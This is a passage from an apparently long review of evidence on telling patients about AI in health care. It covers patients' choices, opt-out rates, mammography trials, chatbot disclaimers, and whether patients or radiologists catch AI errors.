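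The researchers randomized each feature separately, so visits with a clinician were no more likely than other visits to have accurate or approved AI. People chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without, and the researchers could therefore attribute the difference of 18.4 percentage points to the clinician. They estimated the other effects in the same way.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
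|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
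| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data | No information about the data | No significant change |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but that depends partly on the range of performance they offered, which started with AI that was worse than a general practitioner. People strongly avoided AI that poor. Improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician did.

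People were no less likely to choose a visit when told that the training data were skewed than when told nothing about the data, which is worrying for anyone who hopes disclosure will protect minorities. They may have assumed the worst when they had no information, which would explain why they were more likely to choose a visit when told the data were representative. They may also not have realised that skewed data could make the diagnosis less accurate, especially for a rash, which can look different on darker skin. The average could also hide differences between groups, since a wealthy white man has less reason to worry about such data than a poor Black woman. A clinic that disclosed a bias in its data without explaining the effect on accuracy would probably not change many decisions.

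Every visit in this experiment involved AI, so nobody could refuse it. The results show what makes one AI service more attractive than another, but not how many people would prefer a service without AI. They are also averages across all the other features, so they don't show whether a clinician matters less when the AI is excellent.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) tested something closer to a real disclosure by showing 340 US patients simulated labels for a smartwatch app that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Patients compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

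| Information on the label | Change in trust | Change in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator, compared with no mention | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| High performance, compared with low | +16.6 points | +14.9 points |
| A clinician verifies the results, compared with no mention | +15.5 points | +17.9 points |
| Benefit over usual care, compared with no mention | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
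| Patients must opt in to data sharing, compared with having to opt out | +9.0 points | +10.9 points |
| Endorsement by medical experts, compared with no mention | +7.3 points | +9.0 points |
| External validation, compared with internal | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Proactive safety audits, compared with reactive ones | No significant change | No significant change |

External validation and proactive audits had the least influence on patients' choices, but both matter a great deal for oversight. External validation gives some idea of whether a tool works outside the setting where it was developed, and proactive audits could find a fault before it harms many patients. A developer competing for these patients would gain more by advertising an expert's endorsement than by auditing its product properly. However, both versions of the safety information described some kind of audit, so the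 result does not show that patients would accept a device with none.

High performance figures also raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among patients with high health literacy, but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. This gap could easily be wider in ordinary clinics, because 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

Zhu also asked patients to rate single labels. In about 72% of ratings, patients favoured using the device, but in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. Patients seem able to accept AI and still want somebody to check it.

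A British experiment gives some idea of how people choose when they see an error rate next to the word "AI". Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of whom had an eye disease that damages central vision, to rank 13 ways of reading their retinal scans. The options differed in whether a human or AI read the scan first, whether the error rate was 5%, 10% or 20%, and whether a second reader checked the result. Participants cared most about the error rate and the second check. On average, they had almost no preference between a human and AI as the first reader, and little preference between them as the checker.

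This suggests that people may avoid AI partly because they judge it by the label when they lack facts about its accuracy. The evidence is thin, though. More than half of those who started the survey did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Participants also disagreed more than the average shows, with some commenting that only humans should make decisions about humans. A better test would randomly assign patients to see the AI label, the error rate, both or neither, and then offer them a service without AI.

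Accuracy also mattered to people in larger surveys, but how much it mattered varied. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, found that reliability affected the views of 3,030 people in Germany more than cost, transparency or the AI's independence from doctors did. Participants wanted AI to be more reliable than current care. The same paper summarises a Danish conjoint survey in which the hospital feature that mattered most to participants was that doctors remained responsible for diagnosis and treatment. They also cared whether anyone had tested the AI for discrimination. People may find a test result easier to use than a description of the training data, which could explain the contrast with Bracic's finding.

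### When hearing about AI raises trust

Some studies found that patients thought better of doctors who used AI. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (2023), Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 730 UK adults to imagine an appointment where a computer aid recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Participants were more satisfied and more likely to recommend the doctor when the doctor followed the aid's advice.

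This is limited evidence for disclosure, because every participant knew about the aid. The experiment compared doctors who followed it with doctors who did not, so it could not measure the effect of mentioning it. Participants may also have been pleased to get a test that could rule out something serious. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of computer advice. A doctor who overrules the aid may look careless to a patient who knows what it recommended, which could put pressure on doctors to follow bad advice.

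Participants in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* mostly said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Many saw using AI as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. They were thinking about doctors they knew, and some had built up trust over many years. Participants in the advertising experiment and the Doctor M survey had only a short description to judge from, so one mention of AI could easily have changed their opinion a lot.

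In the experiments on robots that prepare intravenous drugs, described earlier, a consent procedure also raised trust. That procedure gave people a feeling of understanding, while Zhu's labels gave them favourable facts. Both can increase acceptance, but only the facts give patients a reason to accept one device and reject another. Even so, a hospital that wants to reassure patients could present only the favourable facts. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a disclosure has worked. It is better to measure whether patients accept good tools more often than bad ones.

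### What patients do in real clinics

Few patients refuse AI when a clinic gives them the chance. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) studied AI at a National Health Service (NHS) screening programme in Scotland, where 93 of the 17,421 women who attended over about seven months opted out (0.5%). In a London deployment described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 43 women opted out and the analysis covered 9,266 cases, which suggests a similar rate.

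The Scottish women had little reason to refuse. Two human readers examined every mammogram as usual, and the AI could only prompt an additional human review. These reviews found 11 more cancers among the 10,889 women in the analysis and led to 55 women being called back for further tests. A woman who opted out therefore gave up about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a cancer found that the usual readers had missed. A computer fault also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Over 50 times as many women missed the AI's help because of the fault as because they refused it, and none of them could have learned about the fault from a notice.

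Patients also rarely seem to refuse note-taking tools. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Those who asked for consent reported that 10% or fewer of their patients declined. In the small palliative care pilot described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, doctors asked 21 patients and all of them agreed.

Survey answers can look very different. In the New York survey by Lawrence and colleagues, described earlier, about 18% of patients said they would refuse a scribe after a brief explanation, and 45% after a detailed one. All of them had reported having a scribe at an earlier appointment, and the health system's policy required doctors to ask for spoken consent at the start of each visit. Many of those who said they would refuse a scribe had therefore probably agreed to one before. Some of the difference probably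 comes from the extra details, which patients may never hear at an ordinary appointment. Refusing is also easier in an online survey than in front of a doctor who would like to use the tool.

Doctors can keep refusals low by choosing whom to ask. Some of the New York doctors relied on a "gut feeling" to identify patients who would not like the scribe. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also found that some doctors did not mention the tool at certain appointments. Not asking spares reluctant patients an awkward conversation but keeps likely refusals out of the statistics. Among British doctors who used scribes, only 63% routinely asked for consent, so other patients never get a clear chance to refuse.

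Patients can also protect themselves by saying less instead of refusing. In New York, 40.8% said they would be more likely to censor what they said about sexual health if a scribe was recording, and 35.0% said the same about mental health. A doctor might record that all of these patients consented and still get a less complete history, so a low refusal rate does not show that disclosure has had little effect.

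Patients' agreement also does not show that they have judged the tool safe. In the British survey, 32% of the doctors who used scribes said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Patients would probably want to know this before agreeing, but they might still accept the scribe if they knew the doctor checked every note.

A small minority may refuse whatever they are told. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports that some people opposed AI note-taking regardless of the circumstances. A clinic can easily respect their wishes, but their refusals wouldn't indicate how accurate the AI scribe was.

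### A woman deciding about a mammogram

A large Swedish trial shows what a patient could learn from a good comparison of screening with and without AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

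Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The table shows what these percentages would mean for 10,000 women if 7 in every 1,000 had a cancer that screening could find.

| Among 10,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers present | 70 | 70 |
| Cancers found | 56 | 52 |
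| Cancers missed | 14 | 18 |
| Women called back who do not have cancer | 149 | 149 |

Screening would miss about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women if it used AI and 1.8 if it didn't. A woman who hears only that "AI can miss cancers" might refuse the use of AI because that seems safer. On these figures, refusing would raise her risk of a missed cancer by about 1 in 2,100 without lowering her chance of a false alarm.

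A more precise warning could mislead her even more. Telling her that screening with AI misses almost one cancer in five would be accurate but alarming, and it would leave out that two radiologists without AI miss more than one in four. She needs both numbers to see which choice is safer.

The benefit may be smaller than this example suggests. The example assumes that both groups had the same number of cancers to find, but the AI group had more diagnoses. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The rates of interval cancers, those found between screenings, differed by much less, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction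 to an 18% increase.

AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Finding the extra cancers early could help if they would otherwise have come to light later, but some might never have caused harm. The panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An honest leaflet could say that AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and that it is less certain how many women will avoid a later diagnosis.

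The figures also might not apply to other clinics. According to *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a single radiologist usually reads mammograms in the United States, while many programmes elsewhere use two. An American woman who refused AI would therefore often get one human reading instead of the two that Swedish women had. AI might help her more than it helped them, or less if her clinic used weaker software.

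A poor warning will not cause many missed cancers if few women refuse AI. Based on the figures in the table, a programme that screens 400,000 women would miss about one more cancer if 0.5% of them refused, and about 19 more if 10% did. A warning frightening enough to get everyone's attention could therefore do more harm than one that most women ignored. The opposite would be true if the AI performed worse than the radiologists, because refusing it would then lower a woman's risk. Telling women how the AI compares with radiologists would support the right decision in both cases, but a bare warning encourages them to refuse good and bad software alike.

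### When the patient has no alternative

A comparison helps a patient choose only if she can get the other option. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), Brown and Yamoah describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and other African countries. It is attractive mainly because it can work where no trained person is available to read them. In an early study in Tanzania, the software scored 0.84 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that if it compared a random patient who had tuberculosis with a random person who did not, it would rate the patient as more likely to have the disease 84% of the time.

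According to Brown and Yamoah, patients in these programmes do not learn that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses a case, the patient may go home untreated and infect other people.

Telling such a patient that "AI can miss tuberculosis" would not help her decide whether to accept it, because refusing could mean that nobody reads her X-ray. If there is no radiologist, she is choosing between screening by AI and no screening, and even quite inaccurate software might be much better than nothing. A warning could still be useful if it encouraged her to return when her cough did not go away, but that is a separate decision from whether to accept the AI.

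Brown and Yamoah describe similar problems with tools that screen for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, and with chatbots in Ghana that may be a patient's first source of medical advice. They propose that patients should know when an autonomous system is making a decision about them, get explanations suited to local conditions, and be able to have a human override the result. The override is the most valuable proposal because it would give patients the alternative they lack. It would also be the hardest to provide, since clinics often use the software because they lack staff. A programme with few doctors might have to reserve human checks for patients whose symptoms continue after the software has cleared them.

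Patients in rich countries can face the same problem. Bracic and colleagues mention an FDA-cleared tool that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's involvement. A technician can operate it, so it could reach patients who have trouble seeing an eye specialist. These patients may want a clinician as much as the people in the conjoint experiment did, but insisting on one could mean going without the test. Nicholson Price, who co-authored the experiment, warns in University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that health systems should not assume clinicians will always be available or have the time or skill to oversee AI.

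In other cases the hospital has an alternative but the patient can't choose it. For example, telling a man on the ward how a sepsis alert compares with the older calculator could please or worry him, but he would have no decision to make.

Alternatives can also disappear as AI spreads. The Swedish programme could offer women two radiologists instead of AI because it still had enough radiologists. But AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and a programme that wanted to save money could cut its staff to match. If 0.5% of women then asked for two human readers, the number of readings would rise by only about 0.4%. If 45% asked, roughly the share who would refuse a scribe in the detailed version of the New York survey, it would rise by about 35%. Unless a programme keeps paying for radiologists it doesn't otherwise need, it can offer everyone a choice only if few people use it.

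## Can patients catch an AI error once they have been warned?

Most patients accept AI when a clinic asks them, and others have no way to refuse it. Both groups could still make it safer if a warning helped them notice its mistakes. But patients can check only what they can see, which varies between systems. A chatbot's user sees its whole answer but usually nothing else. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe can often read the note and compare it with her memory of the visit. With clinical decision support, patients usually see neither the software's output nor the evidence behind it.

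Suppose the Texas clinic sends a woman a report saying that her mammogram is clear. She doesn't know whether the software marked anything, and seeing the marks wouldn't help her much, because she can't tell a faint tumour from healthy tissue. A warning that software can miss cancers gives her no more reason to doubt this report than any other. But she may have evidence that the scan doesn't show, such as a lump she can feel. In that case she should see a doctor even though the mammogram was clear, and a leaflet could tell her so. That advice would be just as good at a clinic without AI, because radiologists miss cancers too.

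Patients like Mr Park can't tell that a sepsis alert is missing, so they depend on clinicians to catch the software's errors. But automation bias affects clinicians too.

### Judging a chatbot's answer

Patients have a better chance of catching an error from a chatbot, because they can read the answer, question it and look things up. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. The researchers took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI's answers, and their ratings put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

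The researchers recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments. Each participant read ten questions with answers. The answers were drawn from 30 written by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate AI answers. In one experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and felt about as confident when wrong as when right.

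In another experiment, participants did not know where the answers came from and imagined that they had asked the questions themselves. All the ratings except validity are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Participants' judgment | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
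| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rejected 13% of the less accurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones, so they may have had a slight ability to tell them apart. But they still accepted most of the less accurate ones, and they rejected doctors' answers more often than either kind of AI answer. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and may have taken clear writing as a sign of good medical advice.

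One of the questions shows how hard the task was. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer sounds cautious and reasonable, and most people would need the doctor's answer to see what was wrong with it.

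The remaining experiment came closer to testing the effect of telling people that AI is involved. The researchers told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. These labels had little effect overall. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in less accurate answers, so knowing that advice came from AI did not appear to protect them from bad advice.

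The "low-accuracy" group included answers that doctors had mostly rated "maybe" accurate. The participants were not ill and could not ask follow-up questions. Current chatbots are also far more accurate than GPT-3, so they should give fewer bad answers. But the remaining bad answers may be no easier to spot, and people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

People had similar trouble with more capable chatbots that they could question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet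 search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group, and were no more likely than that group to choose the right course of action.

Some of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often failed to pick it out. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions, about 34% would have been correct, so their own judgment added very little.

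Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A developer comparing thousands of conversations could have found the inconsistency, but the person who got the dangerous advice could see only their own.

A few people steered a chatbot away from its mistakes. One seems to have deliberately held back information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Bean and colleagues did not vary what people heard about the risk of error, so their results can't show whether a warning would have encouraged more of this. But many participants lacked the knowledge to choose between plausible conditions, so a warning would need to do more than make people read carefully.

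A patient's own beliefs can also make an error harder to notice. In Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a language model played patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Across 1,273 exam cases, the patients' false beliefs lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.3% to 73.8%, and the older GPT-3.5's from 64.0% to 25.0%. For each of the six models tested, more than a third of the errors agreed with the patient's mistaken belief. A real patient given such an answer would have little reason to question it, since it confirmed what she already thought.

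The simulated patients were unusually stubborn and the models are now old, so these figures may overstate the problem. The experiment also tested a remedy that did not rely on the patient, in which one model talked to her and a separate reasoning model made the diagnosis. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Developers can build this kind of check into a product. The patient can do something similar by asking another chatbot, but only if she suspects she needs to.

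### How often chatbots warn people, and whether it helps

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots include warnings, largely because they count different things. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one, but not advice to see a doctor. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of a 2022 model's answers to medical questions, but in only 0.97% of answers from 2025 models.

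Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* that 97% of 908 answers from four models told the patient to consult a professional. Chatbots therefore seem much more likely to say "see a doctor" than "I am not a doctor". The wording also depends on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models mental health questions and found that many answered clinicians as a consulting colleague might, but gave lay users simpler advice with more hedging.

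Results for medical images are harder to reconcile. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, also from 2026, tested three models on children's hip X-rays and found disclaimers in 60.0% to 96.9% of answers. GPT-4o had the highest rate, although Sharma and colleagues had found that its disclaimers on chest X-rays had nearly disappeared by late 2024. Differences in prompts and in what counted as a disclaimer probably explain much of the disagreement. Sharma, Reis and Flathers sent their questions directly to the models, so their counts leave out any permanent warning an app displays near the text box.

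Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a bare disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. But it can't help her identify a bad answer if it appears with nearly every answer. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a doctor and a psychologist judged that about a third of the questions were not urgent and that online advice would be enough at first. Yet 88% of GPT-4o's answers explicitly told the patient to see a professional, so at least 65% of the non-urgent questions got this advice. The models did use more urgent language for more urgent problems. This could help a patient decide how quickly to get care, but she can't judge the quality of an answer from the urgency of the question.

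A disclaimer would help patients catch errors if it appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) examined this using ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear relationship between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A user who judged an answer's safety by whether it carried a disclaimer would have been misled.

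There is less evidence about how disclaimers affect reliance. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with cards describing particular risks, in an experiment with 500 people. Some cards covered health risks and others covered the risks of AI in general. Some participants also read why language models produce such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared health conversations, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

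The fuller information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so the average person who read it trusted AI less than about 67% of those who saw only the generic disclaimer did. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. But on average, people did not feel more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who were less fond of analytical thinking became less confident. Fuller warnings may therefore help most when people already have some idea of what to look for.

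People who can't judge medical advice may be right to feel less confident. However, the experiment measured attitudes and didn't test whether people could find errors. Every group also saw a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the usual one-sentence disclaimer has any effect. Earlier experiments that Zhou and colleagues review found that permanent disclaimers, highlighted expressions of uncertainty and withholding a direct answer can all reduce over-reliance, though the effects varied between tasks and users.

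Repetition may weaken a warning too. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users who see the same message with every answer get used to it and start to ignore it. It adds that people may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both effects are plausible, and a developer could test them fairly easily by planting errors in chatbot answers and varying the warning.

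### Telling people that the AI is wrong 20% of the time

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran an experiment much like this, but with a simulated diagnostic tool instead of a chatbot. They asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had the disease. The students practised until they could apply this rule. They then classified 60 samples with the AI's recommendations and 25 without them.

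The AI was wrong about ten of the 60 samples, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Before starting, 64 students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages give the same information, and both round the true error rate of 16.7% up to 20%.

| What students read | Mistakes on 40/60 samples with the AI | Mistakes on 40/60 samples after its removal | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
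|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27.3% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35.0% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22.3% |

Students who read nothing about accuracy followed about three of the ten wrong recommendations, compared with two for those who read the 80% figure and slightly more than one for those who read the 20% figure. The groups did about equally well on the samples where the AI was right. This is encouraging, because a warning that only made students more suspicious would also have led them to reject correct recommendations.

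But these differences are less certain than the averages suggest. Vicente and Matute split the ten wrong recommendations into two blocks of five. The students who read the 20% figure did significantly better than the uninformed students in the second block, but no other comparison was significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", although the researchers recommend emphasising errors. The groups also didn't differ significantly once the AI was gone. All three had some tendency to repeat its mistake, and the uninformed students' higher rate could be due to chance.

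The students who had read nothing estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet they accepted more wrong recommendations than any other group. They gave their estimates at the end, so they may have worked out the error rate too late to use it. Even so, a person can have a good idea of how often a tool fails and still accept a particular answer that is wrong.

Two further experiments tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, which is closer to what patients usually see. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made mistakes on about 17% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not. After the AI was removed, the figures were about 14% and 28%. The overall difference between the groups was significant.

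When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the warning's effect during AI use largely disappeared. People who read the warning made mistakes on 32% of these samples and those who did not made mistakes on 35%, which was not a significant difference. A group that classified the samples without AI made mistakes on only 4%, so the AI had made people much worse at a task they could easily do alone. Once the AI was removed, error rates fell to 15% in the warned group and 24% in the unwarned group, compared with 6% among people who had never had the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not significant, but only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI.

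Patients would usually be less able to catch an AI error than these participants were. The students had learned the correct rule, could see the sample beside the AI's recommendation, and met the same error ten times. The woman with the mammogram doesn't know the rule, usually can't see the AI's output, and gets one result. A warning can encourage her to look more closely, but that helps only if she can recognise what she sees. Since trained students sometimes ignored the evidence in front of them, an untrained patient seems unlikely to find a tumour the AI missed.

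In other ways, patients may do better than the students, who averaged 18.5 years old and had nothing at stake. A patient has a strong reason to care whether her diagnosis is right, and she knows facts about herself that no invented sample can include. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a patient reading a list of her own medicines than to one reading a scan report.

Warnings can also do harm when the AI works well. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a fair model. They recommend matching the warning to the system's actual accuracy, which a clinic can do only if it has measured that accuracy.

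### Finding mistakes in a visit note

A visit note is much easier for a patient to check, because she was at the visit. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three US health care organisations that let them read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of them considered it serious. The mistakes they thought very serious included wrong diagnoses, medical histories, medicines and allergies, and some notes described a different patient.

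These patients read notes written before AI scribes became common, and they found the mistakes without any warning about AI. Only about a fifth of those invited answered the survey, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. The researchers did not check whether the patients were right or how many mistakes they overlooked, so the survey shows that many patients can find something that looks wrong, but not what share of errors they catch.

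An earlier pilot, *A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes* (2017), gives some idea of how often patients are right when they report a mistake. Bell and colleagues gave patients and their carers a form for commenting on visit notes and received 260 reports, about a fifth of which described a possible mistake. Clinicians who reviewed the safety concerns judged 64% to be definite or possible problems, and over half of the cases they confirmed with patients led to a change in the record or in the patient's care. The form probably mattered as much as the patients' knowledge, since it gave them an easy way to report a mistake and gave the clinic a reason to answer.

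There seems to be no comparable count of the errors that patients catch in AI-written notes. Such a count is needed, because about a third of the British doctors who used scribes in the survey described earlier said that errors occurred often or always. A patient should easily recognise some of these errors, such as an invented symptom or a medicine she has never taken. She is less likely to notice that the scribe left out something she said, because she has to remember it without a prompt. She may not know whether the note correctly records what the doctor heard through a stethoscope.

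Many errors would also go unreported even if patients were able to recognise them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30 of every 1,000 AI-written notes still list a wrong medicine after the doctor has reviewed them. If 40% of these patients open the note, half of the readers notice the mistake, and two-thirds of those who notice it tell the clinic, the clinic will hear about four of the 30. The label "AI helped write this note" might get a few more people to read it, but a message asking the patient to check the medicines and allergies, with a button for reporting mistakes, could raise all three shares.

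American patients also have a legal right to request corrections to their records, whether a person or AI made the mistake. A provider normally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it believes the record is accurate. Sixty days is a long time to leave a wrong allergy on a record, so a patient who finds one would do better to contact the practice immediately.

### When patients are useful detectors

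Patients are most likely to catch an AI error when they can see the output, know the relevant facts themselves and can reach someone who will correct it. The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of system.

| System | Can the patient see the output? | What can she compare it with? | Who could correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram software | Rarely | A lump or other symptom | The radiologist, with a further reading or test |
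| Sepsis alert | No | How ill she feels | A nurse or doctor on the ward |
| Health chatbot | Yes | Her symptoms and history, but rarely the medical facts | A clinician, if she contacts one |
| AI-drafted message from her doctor | Yes | Her medicines and what her doctor told her | The practice that sent it |
| AI-written visit note | Yes, if she opens it | Her memory of the visit | The doctor who signed it |

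Chatbot users see more of the AI's output than most hospital patients do, but they often have the least help in correcting it. A user may notice that the chatbot has misunderstood her symptoms and explain them again. If it has understood her symptoms but gets the medical facts wrong, she needs outside information to catch the error. The conversation may take place without any clinician knowing about it, and a lawsuit can come only after the advice has done harm. Telling users which symptoms need urgent care, whatever the chatbot answers, would probably protect them better than another reminder that it can make mistakes.

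Visit notes meet all three conditions reasonably well, and patients' corrections could also improve the tool. If several patients reported that a scribe had confused two medicines with similar names, the clinic could warn its doctors and ask the developer to fix the problem. Someone would have to collect and compare the corrections, since each doctor might otherwise fix one note and do nothing more. The clinic would also have to remember that it hears about only a few of the errors. In the made-up example, four complaints would mean about 30 wrong notes, and a clinic that received no complaints could still have a faulty scribe.

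## Do clinicians catch AI errors on the patient's behalf?

Clinics often assure patients who can't check an AI's work that a clinician will check it for them, as in the sample wording for Texas. California's exemption for reviewed messages and the framework by Mello, Char and Xu depend on the same assurance. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", but warns that automation bias threatens this principle in practice.

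Doctors tend to trust themselves to catch AI errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that responsibility for decisions stayed with the doctor, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. But three recalled a case in which the AI's output could have strongly influenced them. A doctor can have the final say and still choose what the software suggested, so it is more useful to measure how often doctors decide correctly when the software is wrong.

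### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether 27 radiologists would catch AI errors. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps determine whether a woman needs more tests. Every mammogram came with a category supposedly chosen by AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

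| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions from the AI much better than the others did, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong themselves. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a real clinic could mean needless tests for healthy women.

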